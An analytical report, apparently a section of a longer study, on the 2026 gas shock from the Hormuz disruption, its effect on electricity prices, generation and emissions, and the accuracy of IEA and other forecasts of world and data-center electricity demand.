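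Where a grid has spare power plants and lines, a new data center can lower the average cost of electricity even as it raises demand, because more customers share the fixed cost of existing equipment. The effect depends on how much spare capacity the grid has and how quickly utilities can add more. In Virginia, developers can open a new site in one or two years, while a major transmission line takes much longer.

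## Fuel, price and generation data

Power plants have to generate the electricity that data centers and air conditioners use, so fuel markets and power-plant output are another way to examine the growth in demand. In 2026, however, a war cut gas supplies to many power plants, so rising demand explains only part of the year's changes in fuel prices and generation.

### The gas shock of 2026

Liquefied natural gas (LNG) is natural gas cooled to a liquid so that ships can carry it. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates ship theirs through the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman. The strait carried nearly 20% of the world's LNG before war broke out at the end of February 2026, when shipping through it almost stopped.

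From March to June, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates loaded 35 billion cubic meters less LNG than a year earlier, according to the IEA's *Gas Market Report, Q3-2026* (2026). Producers elsewhere replaced 27 billion of that, as new plants opened in North America and Africa and older ones received more gas. World LNG production therefore fell by only 8 billion cubic meters, or 4%.

A billion cubic meters of gas contains about 10 TWh of heat, and a modern power plant turns roughly half of that into electricity. If power plants had absorbed the whole net loss, they would have produced about 40 TWh less in those four months. But factories and heating systems shared the loss, and coal plants could replace some of the missing output.

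Gas prices moved far more than supply, because few buyers can do without gas at short notice. In the second quarter, the European benchmark price averaged nearly $16 per million British thermal units (about 293 kilowatt-hours of heat), 32% more than a year earlier. Asian spot prices averaged $17.50, up 45%. Before the war, gas cost slightly more in Europe than in Asia. From March to June it cost $2.10 more in Asia, so sellers with flexible contracts sent ships there.

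### From gas prices to electricity prices

In most wholesale electricity markets, the operator accepts offers from power plants, starting with the cheapest, until they cover demand. The last plant it needs sets the price for all of them. Wind, solar and nuclear plants cost little to run and come first, so on many evenings the last plant burns gas.

At the European gas price of the second quarter, fuel for a plant that is 50% efficient cost about $109 per megawatt-hour of electricity, up from $83 a year earlier. European plants also have to buy emission permits. The IEA's *Affordability and competitiveness take centre stage* (2026) gives an average permit price of €75 per tonne for 2025, which adds roughly $35 per megawatt-hour. Fuel and permits together therefore rose from about $118 to $144, or 22%.

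The effect on the average electricity price depends on how often such a plant sets the price. Suppose the price is $50 in all other hours, in both years. The average then rises by about 15% if gas sets the price half the time, and by less than 5% if gas sets it a tenth of the time.

The IEA reports very different changes across markets for the second quarter of 2026, compared with the same months of 2025.

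| Market | Change in average spot price | Role of gas |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | More than +30% | Gas plants often set the price |
| Japan | More than +30% | Gas plants run on imported LNG |
| India | Less than +10% | LNG has a small part in generation |
| United States | Almost none | Gas plants burn domestic gas |
| Australia | About −45% | Renewables and batteries replaced gas at busy times |

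Even if gas set the price in every hour, the worked example would not account for the whole European increase. Something else must have contributed, probably the heat waves in June. In several European markets, the difference between the midday low and the evening peak reached $600 per megawatt-hour. *IEA Mid-Year Analysis 2026* reports that the average price in the European Union was about $105 per megawatt-hour in the first half of the year, up 15%. Prices must therefore have risen little in the first quarter, when the war had affected only March.

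National average prices within Europe also diverged. In March, they were 18% higher than a year earlier in Italy and 5% higher in Germany, but 16% lower in France and 22% lower in Spain, according to an analysis by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie reported in Oilfield Technology's *The global LNG market faces disruption of 80 mtpa of Gulf supply* (2026). France gets most of its electricity from nuclear plants, and Spain gets more than half from renewables, so both need gas less often.

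According to the IEA's *Prices*, the United States makes about 40% of its electricity from gas, a larger share than India does, yet its wholesale price hardly changed. American export terminals can liquefy only a limited amount of gas. Once they are full, a higher price in Asia cannot increase exports, and the domestic price depends mainly on domestic supply and demand.

The United States accounts for nearly half of the world's data-center electricity use, so the shock largely missed the grids with the most AI computing. American electricity prices are also a poor measure of data-center demand. They rose about 40% in the first half of 2025, mostly because of higher gas prices and cold weather after an unusually cheap year, and then barely changed in the second quarter of 2026. Data centers added load throughout, but gas prices and weather can easily hide their effect on the national average,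 even where data centers strain a local grid.

### Effects on electricity demand

Expensive gas can lead some customers to use less electricity, either because they pay more or because their government tells them to. It can also leave power plants short of fuel in countries that cannot outbid richer buyers for LNG, so that people use less electricity than they are willing to pay for. Both reductions appear as lower demand in the IEA's figures.

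Pakistan and Bangladesh are the IEA's main examples. Both rely on imported LNG and are much more sensitive to its price than rich countries. Fuel conservation measures there have reduced electricity use. Fertilizer factories, which use gas as a raw material, also produced less in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan because less LNG was available. Wood Mackenzie (2026) expects some emerging Asian economies to face both higher prices and lower demand, since they cannot absorb the cost as wealthier countries can.

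Such losses can be severe for a country and still barely affect world growth. If a group of importers that uses 2% of the world's electricity had to cut its use by 5%, world demand would fall by about 29 TWh, taking a tenth of a percentage point off growth in 2026. But 29 TWh is about a seventh of the 197 TWh speed-up that the IEA's forecast implies. If the fuel returned in 2027, the recovery would raise that year's growth by about the same amount, much as a return to ordinary weather raises growth after a mild summer.

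The shock hardly changed the IEA's global forecast because most of the expected growth is in places that need little LNG for electricity. China and India account for about 70% of the speed-up. India generates little of its power from gas, and China cut its LNG imports by 12% from March to June while producing more gas at home. The United States has its own gas. Europe and Japan depend on imports, but they could pay for them or run other plants instead.

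Existing factories, vehicle chargers, air conditioners and data centers also continued to need electricity. AI sites are so expensive to build that leaving the chips idle would usually cost an operator far more than paying higher electricity prices for a few months. A long shortage could have a larger effect by closing factories and reducing household incomes.

### The disruption since July

The IEA's gas forecast put world LNG supply in 2026 at about the 2025 level, assuming that the strait would reopen fully in the third quarter. An interim agreement between the United States and Iran in mid-June made that plausible, and Asian spot prices fell 12% within two weeks.

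The recovery soon stalled. After an attack on one of its tankers in early July, Qatar sent no LNG through the Strait of Hormuz for more than three weeks, according to gCaptain's *Qatar Sends First LNG Shipment Through Hormuz in Three Weeks* (2026), published on 30 July. The IEA published its electricity forecast on 23 July, during this renewed stoppage. By late July, Wood Mackenzie put the price of European gas above €60 per megawatt-hour, or $20 per million British thermal units, more than 50% higher than on 12 June.

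Asian Oil and Gas' *Qatar-Linked LNG Tankers Resume Hormuz Transits* (2026) reports that ship-tracking data showed no Qatar-linked LNG tankers crossing the Strait of Hormuz in August, though some may have crossed with their transponders off. Visible traffic picked up in September, but Qatar still extended its suspension of contracted shipments into November and early December, according to The National's *Qatar extends LNG force majeure as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply* (2026).

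By early November, Qatar was loading about half as much LNG as before the war, as gCaptain's *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (2026) reports. Rahman (2026), in *Qatar LNG exports hit highest level since war began*, gives a projection of 3.3 million tonnes for November.

The IEA has accordingly lowered its forecast and now expects world LNG supply to fall 3% in 2026 if flows through the strait remain largely disrupted, according to EconoTimes' *IEA Forecasts 3% LNG Supply Drop as Gulf Disruption Delays Relief* (2026). 金融界's *IEA预计伊朗战争将致全球LNG产量创有记录以来最大年度降幅* (2026) puts the fall at almost 20 billion cubic meters, the largest annual drop on record. It also reports that producers outside the Gulf replaced about two-thirds of the lost supply from March to October, compared with three-quarters up to June.

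Power plants could generate about 100 TWh from 20 billion cubic meters of gas, roughly a tenth of the forecast growth in world electricity demand in 2026. That is an upper limit on the direct loss of electricity, because much of the gas would have gone to other uses.

Europe also entered the winter with little gas in storage. ABN AMRO's *Gas Market Strategist*, written when storage was 65% full instead of the usual 82%, reported prices above €70 per megawatt-hour. At €70, fuel alone costs a 50%-efficient plant €140 per megawatt-hour of electricity. The bank expected gas prices of €45 to €50 in the fourth quarter if the strait reopened and €70 to €80 if it stayed closed. A cold winter could set off a bidding war for spare LNG cargoes, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *European gas storage*. The IEA thinks this risk could last well into 2027 (*Low storage buffers in Europe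 could prolong global gas market tightness*, 2026).

A longer disruption would probably change the fuel mix more than total electricity use. In July, the IEA expected gas-fired generation to recover in 2027. If gas stays scarce, more of that electricity will have to come from coal, and importers such as Pakistan and Bangladesh will take longer to recover. The IEA's *Coal Mid-Year Update 2026* forecasts that world coal demand will fall 0.4% in 2027 if tensions ease. The IEA says demand could rise instead if LNG shipments remain constrained.

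### How power plants meet the added demand

The IEA expects electricity from renewable sources to grow more than 8% in 2026 and to overtake electricity from coal, after nearly matching it in 2025. Solar accounts for most of the increase, about 600 TWh, and passes wind to become the second-largest renewable source after hydropower. Nuclear output grows more slowly than in 2025 because of maintenance and delays to new reactors. Gas-fired output stays roughly flat. Coal-fired output rises 1.4%, according to The Jordan Times' *Coal-fired power generation rising globally on Mideast war* (2026).

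Renewables supplied 33% of the world's electricity in 2025, so 8% growth in renewable generation adds about 2.6 percentage points (33% × 8%) to growth in total generation. If power lines lose the same share of electricity as before, total generation has to grow 3.6%, as fast as demand. Nuclear and fossil fuels would then contribute the remaining one percentage point or so.

| Source | Share of generation in 2025 | Growth in 2026 | Contribution (percentage points) |
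|---|---|---|---|
| Renewables | 33% | 8% | 2.6 |
| Coal | about 33% | 1.4% | 0.5 |
| Nuclear | about 9% | 2% (assumed) | 0.2 |
| Gas, oil and other | about 25% | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 3.3 |

The contributions fall 0.3 points short of 3.6, but the inputs are approximate. Renewables growth of 9%, which is consistent with "more than 8%", would close the gap. A 1% rise in gas and oil would close most of it and still leave gas output roughly flat.

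The IEA's longer comparison suggests that renewables may grow faster than 8% a year. Their share rises from 33% in 2025 to 37% in 2027, while total demand grows 7.5%. If those shares were exact, renewable output would have to rise by about a fifth in two years, or nearly 10% a year. But the IEA rounds the shares to whole percentages, so the true rate could be little more than 8%.

Coal generation can fall in 2027 even though electricity demand grows 3.8%. If renewables grow 9% from a share of about 35%, they contribute 3.1 percentage points of that growth. Nuclear output grows more than 4% as new reactors open in China and India, which contributes another 0.4 points. That leaves 0.3 points for all fossil fuels. A 2% recovery in gas generation would add more than that, so coal generation would have to fall slightly.

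Countries differed widely in how they replaced expensive gas, which the world totals don't show. In South Korea, coal-fired generation was 30% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The IEA attributes this to low nuclear output and higher gas prices. Since the war affected only one month of that quarter, nuclear outages probably explain most of the increase. In Japan, coal demand is on course to fall 1% for the year, but the IEA thinks power plants there burned more coal than they would have without the crisis.

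### Carbon dioxide from power plants

The IEA forecasts that carbon dioxide emissions from electricity generation will rise about 1% in 2026 and stay flat in 2027. The small increase in coal-fired output is enough to explain the 2026 rise. A coal plant emits roughly 0.95 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, about twice the average for gas and oil plants. Given the shares above, coal causes nearly three-quarters of the sector's emissions, so a 1.4% rise in coal-fired output, with gas unchanged, raises the total by about 1%.

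The increase is about 130 million tonnes, out of a total of roughly 13.4 billion. This calculation assumes that generation is 10% higher than consumption, putting it at about 31,500 TWh in 2025, and that renewables and nuclear plants emit nothing.

Demand growth caused only part of the rise in emissions. Switching from gas to coal raises emissions even if electricity use doesn't grow. Moving 100 TWh of generation from gas to coal adds about 50 million tonnes, nearly two-fifths of the forecast increase. The IEA says weather also increased coal- and oil-fired generation in the first half of 2026, and El Niño can reduce hydropower and wind output. Before the war, the IEA's *Global electricity demand on course to expand robustly in 2025 and 2026* (2025) had forecast a slight fall in emissions for 2026.

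The IEA expects emissions from electricity to grow 6% in Southeast Asia in 2026 and fall 5% in the European Union, The Jordan Times reports. The IEA's forecast of flat world emissions in 2027 depends on gas, renewables and nuclear power replacing coal, so the continued disruption at Hormuz makes that forecast less certain.

### Which plants supply new data centers

World totals cannot show which power plants supply the additional electricity that data centers use. Data centers would add 82 TWh of demand in 2026 if their use grew 17% again. The increase in solar output could supply that seven times over, but the increase in coal-fired output, about 145 TWh, could also cover it. The same comparisons could be made for air conditioners or electric vehicles. Because a grid mixes the output of all its plants, the source is obvious only for a site that runs entirely on its own gas turbines.

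Analysts therefore use one of two methods. The average method gives each kilowatt-hour an equal share of the grid's total emissions. The marginal method counts only the emissions of the plants that run more because of the new load. The table applies several emission rates to 82 TWh of additional data-center use.

| Source of the additional electricity | Carbon dioxide per kWh (kg) | Emissions (million tonnes) | Compared with the forecast rise in power-sector emissions |
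|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, wind or nuclear | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| World average | 0.43 | 35 | 26% |
| Modern gas plant | 0.4 | 33 | 24% |
| Coal plant | 0.95 | 78 | 58% |

Growth in data centers could account for none of the rise in power-sector emissions in 2026 or for more than half of it, depending on the method. The average emissions rate is especially misleading for growth. Applied to all 1,030 TWh of new demand, it gives an increase of about 440 million tonnes, more than three times what the IEA forecasts. The result is too high because the average includes every old coal plant, while much of the new demand coincides with new renewable output.

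The marginal method is better suited to a new data center, but its result changes by the hour. In Spain, wholesale prices were negative in 17% of hours in the first half of 2026, up from 10% in 2025. At such times, wind and solar farms can often produce more than the grid can use, so additional load may cause almost no emissions. After sunset, the same load may need a gas plant. If gas supplied a steady load for the other 83% of hours, the load's marginal emissions rate would be about 0.33 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. Data centers run day and night, so solar power alone cannot supply them without batteries.

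Over several years, new electricity demand also affects which plants companies build or close. If factories, permits and grid connections limit how fast solar can grow, then without data centers developers would have built the same amount of solar, and fossil plants would now be running less. If a technology company's contract pays for a solar farm that nobody would otherwise have built, part of the additional supply is clean. World generation figures are the same in both cases.

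American coal use shows how hard it is to attribute changes to data centers. It rose more than 9.5% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to fall 7% in 2026. Data centers added load in both years, so they cannot explain why coal use would rise in one and fall in the next. The IEA attributes the 2025 rise partly to higher gas prices and the 2026 fall partly to cheap gas and new renewable plants. It also says that growing demand, including from data centers, has helped keep coal plants open, so coal use might fall further without data centers.

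### Emissions from data centers

Kitson reports that the IEA, in its latest estimate, from the November *World Energy Outlook*, expects data centers' carbon dioxide emissions to rise 70% by 2030. Their electricity use would roughly double by then, to about 1,000 TWh. If both figures start from 2025 and refer to the same scenario, emissions per kilowatt-hour would fall by a little under a fifth.

At the world average emissions rate, generating the 485 TWh that data centers used in 2025 would have released roughly 210 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 1.5% of the power sector's total. A 70% increase would bring that to around 350 million tonnes in 2030. The 2025 figure could be too high or too low. Nearly half of the electricity was used in the United States, where coal has a smaller share than it does worldwide, but data centers in China draw on a grid with much more coal.

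## Past forecasts, other forecasters and the data since July

Comparing the IEA's forecasts for 2024 and 2025 with what happened gives a rough idea of how far its forecast for 2026 could miss.

### The IEA's successive forecasts

The table lists the growth rates for world electricity demand that the IEA has published since January 2024. Its annual report that month, *Electricity 2024*, forecast average growth of 3.4% a year through 2026.

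| Published | Growth in 2024 | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 3.4% (three-year average) | 3.4% (three-year average) | 3.4% (three-year average) |
| July 2024 | about 4% | about 4% | – |
| February 2025 | 4.3% (estimate) | 4% | 3.8% |
| July 2025 | 4.4% (estimate) | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| February 2026 | 4.4% (estimate) | 3% (estimate) | 3.6% (average to 2030) |
| July 2026 | – | 3% (estimate) | 3.6% |

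The IEA's forecast of demand growth in 2026 barely changed between February 2025 and July 2026, despite a trade conflict, a war and a boom in AI investment. Its figure for 2025 fell by one percentage point. In February 2025, the IEA expected growth to slow by 0.2 percentage points between 2025 and 2026. By July 2025 it expected growth to rise by 0.4 points, and a year later by 0.6. The forecast speed-up grew because growth in 2025 was weaker than expected, while the IEA slightly lowered its forecast for 2026. If the AI boom raised the 2026 forecast, other revisions lowered it by more.

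The IEA's growth rates for the two years combined have also fallen. Its February 2025 rates imply that the world would use 8.0% more electricity in 2026 than in 2024. Its July 2025 rates imply 7.1%, and its latest rates 6.7%. Based on the current estimate for 2024, the drop from 8.0% to 6.7% lowers expected electricity use in 2026 by about 345 TWh.

The growth forecast in July 2026 is faster than growth in 2025 and faster than the average of the past decade, which the IEA puts at 2.8% a year, or about 700 TWh. It is slower than growth in 2024, and slightly slower than the 3.7% that the IEA forecast for 2026 in July 2025.

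### How large the errors have been

The IEA's early-year forecasts have missed that year's growth in electricity demand by about one percentage point. Growth in 2024 was 1.0 point above the average forecast in January 2024, and growth in 2025 was 1.0 point below the February 2025 forecast. The mid-year forecasts, which use several months of data, were closer. The July 2024 forecast was about 0.4 points too low for that year, and the July 2025 forecast was 0.3 points too high.

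The IEA made its July 2026 forecast for 2026 midway through the year, so an error of 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points would be ordinary. That is 85 to 115 TWh, or about half of the speed-up. Before later data came in, it was therefore reasonable to expect faster growth than in 2025, but the size of the acceleration was very uncertain. The forecast for 2027 is weaker evidence, because an error of one point would be nearly 300 TWh, while the IEA expects growth to rise by only another 0.2 points that year.

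Two years are too few for a reliable average error, and both were unusual. Heat raised demand in 2024 and mild weather lowered it in parts of Asia in 2025, so a forecaster who assumed ordinary weather would have erred in the same directions as the IEA. The IEA's July 2025 press release, *Global electricity demand to keep growing robustly through 2026 despite economic headwinds*, gives average growth of 2.6% for 2015 to 2023. Predicting that rate for both years would have been about as accurate as the IEA's forecasts, with errors of 1.8 percentage points for 2024 and 0.4 for 2025, an average of 1.1 against the IEA's 1.0.

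The July 2025 country forecasts show where the error for 2025 came from. The differences in TWh in the table are based on the consumption levels worked out earlier for each economy.

| Economy | Growth forecast for 2025 | Growth in 2025, latest estimate | Difference (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.0% | 5.2% | +18 |
| India | 4.0% | 1.6% | −37 |
| United States | 2.3% | 2.1% | −8 |
| European Union | 1.1% | 0.9% | −5 |
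| Rest of the world | – | – | −51 |
| World | 3.3% | 3.0% | −83 |

India accounts for more than two-fifths of the shortfall. Its demand had grown 1.4% in the first half of 2025, according to the IEA, so growth of 4% for the year required roughly 6.6% in the second half. Actual growth was closer to 2%. The agency correctly forecast a similar recovery in China, where demand grew 3.7% in the first half and more than 6% in the second, helped by the hot October. Forecasting a recovery is reasonable after an unusually weak first half, but the result depends heavily on the weather in India and China.

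The IEA attributed part of its first downgrade for 2025, from 4% to 3.3%, to a weaker economic outlook. The International Monetary Fund had lowered its forecast of world growth because of uncertainty over trade tariffs. The IEA did not cite data centers as a reason for the downgrade, and it raised its forecast for the United States from 2.1% to 2.3% as investment in AI continued to climb.

Later revisions turned the IEA's expected acceleration in US demand growth into a slowdown. In July 2025, the agency expected growth to rise from 2.1% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025, driven by data centers. It now estimates 2.8% for 2024 and 2.1% for 2025. Data-center use did grow rapidly in 2025, but the revised figures show a slowdown because growth in 2024 had been stronger than the early data suggested. The IEA has also cut its forecast for US growth in 2026 from 2.2% to 1.8%, a difference of about 17 TWh.

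### Why the 2025 total changed and the growth rate did not

Between February and July 2026 the IEA raised its estimate of world consumption in 2025 from 28,200 to 28,600 TWh and kept growth at 3%. A growth rate depends on the ratio between two years:

growth in 2025 = (consumption in 2025 ÷ consumption in 2024) − 1

When statisticians find consumption they had missed, such as electricity from factories' own power plants, they usually find it in earlier years too. Raising the 2024 and 2025 figures by 1.4% each leaves the growth rate unchanged. The February figures imply consumption of about 27,380 TWh in 2024, and the July figures imply about 27,770 TWh. Of the 400 TWh added to the 2025 figure, only about 12 TWh (3%) adds to that year's increase. If the IEA had raised only the 2025 figure, growth that year would have been 4.5%.

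In its July summary, the IEA does not explain the new total. The most likely cause is more complete reports from national governments, since the IEA made its February estimate only weeks after the year ended.

A much smaller revision could matter more if it affected only one year. If the IEA added 86 TWh, or 0.3% of the total, to consumption in 2025 and left 2024 and 2026 unchanged, its estimate of growth in 2025 would rise to 3.3%, its forecast for 2026 would fall to 3.3%, and the acceleration would disappear. The IEA's 0.7-point revision of US growth in 2024 was larger as a share of US consumption.

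### Whether 2026 is on course for 3.6%

Consumption figures since July suggest that world growth in 2026 will fall short of the forecast, mainly because of China. The IEA forecast in July that China's electricity use would grow 5.5% in 2026. It had grown 5.3% in the first half, so meeting the forecast required growth of a little under 6% in the second half. From July to October, it grew by less than 2%. Growth over the first ten months was 3.7%, according to the National Energy Administration.

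China's electricity use would have to grow by about 14% in November and December for growth to reach 5.5% for the year. In October 2025, its strongest month that year, growth was 10.4%. If use grows by between zero and 6% in the last two months, growth for the year will be between 3.1% and 4.1%. The IEA's figure may differ by a few tenths of a point, because the official total covers more.

India's electricity demand is growing faster than the IEA forecast. It rose 11.7% from April to October and 11% in November. If growth was between zero and 6% from January to March and is about 5% in December, growth for the year will be between 8% and 10%, compared with 7% in the forecast. But India uses a sixth as much electricity as China, so its extra growth makes up for only part of the missing demand.

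| Growth in China | Growth in India | Change from the IEA's forecast (TWh) | World growth | World speed-up (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 7% | 0 | 3.6% | 197 |
| 4.1% | 10% | −86 | 3.3% | 111 |
| 3.7% | 9% | −140 | 3.1% | 57 |
| 3.1% | 8% | −212 | 2.9% | −15 |

These results assume that demand in all other countries grows as the IEA forecast. The United States and the European Union are unlikely to make up the 140 TWh difference. One percentage point of growth is about 42 TWh in the United States and 26 TWh in the European Union, so demand in both would have to grow by about 4% instead of 2%. It has not grown that fast in either of them in the past two years. If the difference were spread across all countries except China and India, combined demand growth in those countries would have to rise from 2.3% to 3.1%.

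On these figures, the most plausible outcome is therefore that world electricity demand grows by around 3.1%, barely faster than in 2025. The IEA's forecast would then be 0.5 percentage points too high, a somewhat larger error than in its two previous mid-year forecasts. The IEA had named a strong El Niño as a reason for higher demand, and the two did coincide in India. But mild weather and the comparison with a hot autumn the year before had a larger, opposite effect on growth in China.

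AI could also account for a larger share of the speed-up if the speed-up is smaller. If data-center use grows 17% in 2026, as it did in 2025, it will add 12 TWh more than it added in 2025. That is 6% of a 197 TWh speed-up but 21% of a 57 TWh one. If AI-focused and other sites each keep their 2025 pace, data-center use will grow 20%, and the shares will be 14% and 47%. Data-center growth is the same for both speed-ups, so the share rises only because the speed-up is smaller. Data centers' share of total demand growth hardly changes, rising from 8% to 9% in the 17% case.

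When the acceleration is near zero, the calculation is uninformative, because a few terawatt-hours from any source could account for all of it. A claim in early 2027 that data centers caused half of the year's acceleration could be arithmetically correct even if it referred to an increase of less than 30 TWh, compared with world electricity use of nearly 30,000 TWh.

### Other organizations' forecasts and estimates

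Forecasters in China made much the same mistake as the IEA. At the start of 2026, the China Electricity Council expected national electricity consumption to grow 5% to 6%, and the IEA's forecast of 5.5% was the midpoint of that range. Their agreement was weak evidence for that figure, because both relied on similar information about industry and neither could know how mild the second half of the year would be.

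In India, the rating agency ICRA's forecast of 8.5% growth for the fiscal year to March 2027 looks low. Growth was 11.7% in the first seven months and 11% in November, so it would have to average only a little over 2% from December to March to match the forecast. A warm winter could slow growth by reducing heating, but probably not by that much unless industry also weakens.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) differs from the IEA on timing. Its *Short-Term Energy Outlook* forecast in January 2026 that US electricity use would grow about 1% in 2026 and 3% in 2027, mainly because of large computing centers. The IEA's July forecast for US growth in 2026 was 1.8%. At the EIA's rates, the country would add about 43 TWh in 2026 and 129 TWh in 2027, or about 85 TWh more in the second year. That difference is comparable to the entire additional speed-up of 70 to 100 TWh that the IEA forecasts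 for the world in 2027. Both EIA rates are rounded, which leaves a wide margin of error, and the forecast is almost a year old. Still, it suggests that American data centers could matter much more to a world speed-up in 2027 than in 2026.

The energy think tank Ember independently estimates past world electricity demand. Its *Global Electricity Review 2025* put demand growth in 2024 at 4.0%, while the IEA says 4.4%. Ember measures demand as generation plus net imports, so it includes losses that the IEA subtracts, and the two also fill gaps in national data differently. The 0.4-point gap between their estimates for 2024 is as large as the IEA's usual error in its mid-year forecasts. Ember attributed 0.7 points of the growth in 2024 to hotter weather, and about the same amount to data centers, electric vehicles and heat pumps combined.

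Ember also found slow growth in the first half of 2025, at 2.6%. Both series therefore show that growth slowed sharply after 2024, but the size of a change of a few tenths of a point remains uncertain.

### How earlier data-center forecasts for 2026 turned out

In *Electricity 2024*, the IEA estimated that data centers, AI and cryptocurrency mining together used 460 TWh in 2022. It projected 620 to 1,050 TWh for 2026, with a base case of just over 800. The IEA wrote in the summary that consumption could exceed 1,000 TWh, so many news articles presented the upper end of the range as the forecast.

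Comparing the earlier forecast with current estimates requires adding cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA's newer data-center figures omit. If data centers use 17% to 20% more electricity in 2026 than in 2025, they will use about 567 to 582 TWh. Mining probably adds 150 to 200 TWh, for a total of about 715 to 780 TWh. That total is within the forecast's range and up to 11% below its base case. The upper end of the range is more than a third above the total.

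How accurate the IEA's forecast was depends on whose estimate of current consumption is right. S&P Global's estimate for 2025, which also includes mining, is 788 TWh. If that is right, consumption nearly reached the IEA's base case a year early and will be well above it in 2026.

The IEA was less accurate about the split between AI and other data center use. It estimated that the AI servers Nvidia had shipped in 2023 would use about 7.3 TWh a year, and it expected the AI industry to use at least ten times as much in 2026 as in 2023. Ten times 7.3 TWh is 73 TWh, but the agency now puts AI-focused data centers at roughly 103 TWh in 2024 and 155 TWh in 2025. The comparison is loose, because those sites also contain cooling equipment and ordinary servers, and because "at least" allowed for more than a tenfold increase. Even so, AI appears to have grown faster than the IEA expected and the rest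 of the sector more slowly, so the two errors partly canceled in the total.

The IEA's projections of data center electricity use in 2030 have changed little since it began to model AI in detail. In July 2025 it said US data centers would use 240 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024. Its February 2026 forecast implies growth of about 210 TWh between 2025 and 2030. Adding the increase of roughly 43 TWh in 2025 gives about 253 TWh for 2024 to 2030. The IEA's base case for data centers worldwide rose from 945 TWh in its 2025 report to 950 TWh a year later.

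Investment has risen much faster than these projections. As of mid-2025, Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft had committed to spend $320 billion that year. According to the IEA, five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion in 2025 and planned to raise that by 75% in 2026. The fifth company accounts for part of the difference. The agency did not raise its electricity projections in proportion because of shortages of chips, grid equipment and connections. The projection for 2030 is stable, but the IEA thinks that spending to relieve those shortages, together with rapid adoption of energy-intensive uses of AI, could push consumption after 2030 higher than any of its cases now show.

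### The internet precedent

Forecasts of runaway electricity use by computers are older than today's AI. In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in the *Forbes* article *Dig More Coal: The PCs Are Coming* that the internet used about 8% of American electricity, and that it was reasonable to expect half of the grid to power the digital economy within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the underlying calculation the same year and found the 8% figure about eight times too high, with the internet's actual share closer to 1%. Among other problems, the calculation assumed far too much power for ordinary computers and network equipment.

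Later forecasts also overshot. *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* (Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler, 2015) projected that data centers would use about 3,000 TWh in 2030 in its expected case and more than 1,100 TWh in its best case. The IEA now projects roughly 1,000 TWh, below both figures even after several years of the AI boom.

Data centers' electricity use instead stayed nearly flat for most of the 2010s. Eric Masanet, Arman Shehabi and colleagues estimated in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020) that it rose 6%, from 194 TWh in 2010 to 205 TWh in 2018. The amount of computing, measured in programs or virtual machines running on servers, grew 6.5-fold over the same period.

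The relation between work, efficiency and electricity is simple:

growth factor for electricity = growth factor for work ÷ improvement in efficiency

From 2010 to 2018, computing grew by a factor of 6.5 and efficiency improved by a factor of about 6.1, so electricity use rose by about 6%. On average, computing grew 26% a year and the electricity needed per unit of it fell 20% a year. Most of the efficiency gain came from three changes. Companies moved from small server rooms to large, well-run sites. Software let one machine do jobs that had previously occupied several mostly idle ones. Servers also improved, especially by drawing less power when idle.

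Those who expect AI to repeat this pattern can point to a tenfold yearly improvement in the energy AI needs for a given task, much faster than any efficiency gain in the 2010s. Electricity is a large cost for AI companies, so they have good reason to keep improving efficiency. Forecasters around 2000 also extrapolated from a few years of very fast growth, and the grid queues of 2026, which are full of duplicate requests, could lead forecasters to make the same mistake.

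The precedent is less relevant to estimates of current electricity use. Huber and Mills overestimated how much electricity the internet was already using because they had almost no measurements to check against. If today's estimate were eight times too high, the true world total would be roughly 50 TWh, less than half of the 110 TWh that four companies alone reported using in 2024.

Efficiency gains also no longer fully offset growth in computing work. Dividing work by efficiency gives flat electricity use for the 2010s but rapid growth for AI-focused sites in 2025. If efficiency at those sites improved tenfold while work grew 15-fold, their electricity use rose 50%.

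Some of the earlier savings are also hard to repeat. A company can move its servers out of an inefficient building only once, and the newest AI sites can save little more on cooling and power conversion. Masanet and colleagues thought that known efficiency measures could offset roughly one more doubling of computing after 2018, and they urged governments to prepare for growth beyond that.

Forecasters have since underestimated demand as well. In 2016, the Berkeley laboratory expected US data centers to use about 73 TWh in 2020. Its 2024 report estimated that they had already used 76 TWh in 2018 and that they used 176 TWh in 2023. Someone who expected flat use because of the internet scare would have missed more than half of the demand in 2023.

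Heavy investment does not show which side is right, because investors could be overestimating demand for AI. Telecommunications companies made that mistake around 2000, when they spent enormous sums on fiber-optic cable, much of which lay unused for years. Like unused cable, chips that nobody has switched on use little electricity, so a collapse in AI demand would lower consumption after 2026 more than it would change the growth already under way. The disagreement over longer forecasts is about whether people and companies will keep finding new work for AI faster than engineers make it more efficient. The 2010s show that efficiency can keep pace with a sixfold increase in computing, but they give little guidance on 15-fold growth in a single year.

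### The demand outlook in the November World Energy Outlook

The IEA published its *World Energy Outlook 2026* on 19 November. Its scenarios show whether the year's events changed the agency's view of the long-term direction, but they do not update the July forecast for 2026 and 2027.

Simon Evans of Carbon Brief (2026), in *'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*, reports that the IEA's main scenarios are close to those in its 2025 edition despite the loss of gas and oil from the Gulf. Argus Media reported that electricity demand in the 2025 edition rises by about 40% by 2035 in two scenarios and by more than 50% in the one that reaches net-zero emissions. Those increases work out to about 3.1% and at least 3.8% a year from 2024.

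The IEA's forecast of 3.6% a year through 2030 is thus faster than the average in the two less ambitious scenarios. If demand follows that forecast and then reaches the 40% mark in 2035, growth after 2030 has to slow to about 2.6% a year. According to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*, the agency expects electricity use to nearly double by 2050. A full doubling from 2025 would take growth of 2.8% a year, which matches the average of the past decade and is lower than the rates in the July forecast.

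The Stated Policies Scenario adds firmly developed plans to the existing measures in the Current Policies Scenario. The net-zero scenario starts from a limit on warming and works out what would be needed to meet it, so its faster growth in electricity use comes mainly from replacing oil, gas and coal in vehicles, buildings and factories, which doesn't require more AI. The 2026 edition adds a case in which governments respond more strongly to the Hormuz crisis and oil and gas use declines more steeply.

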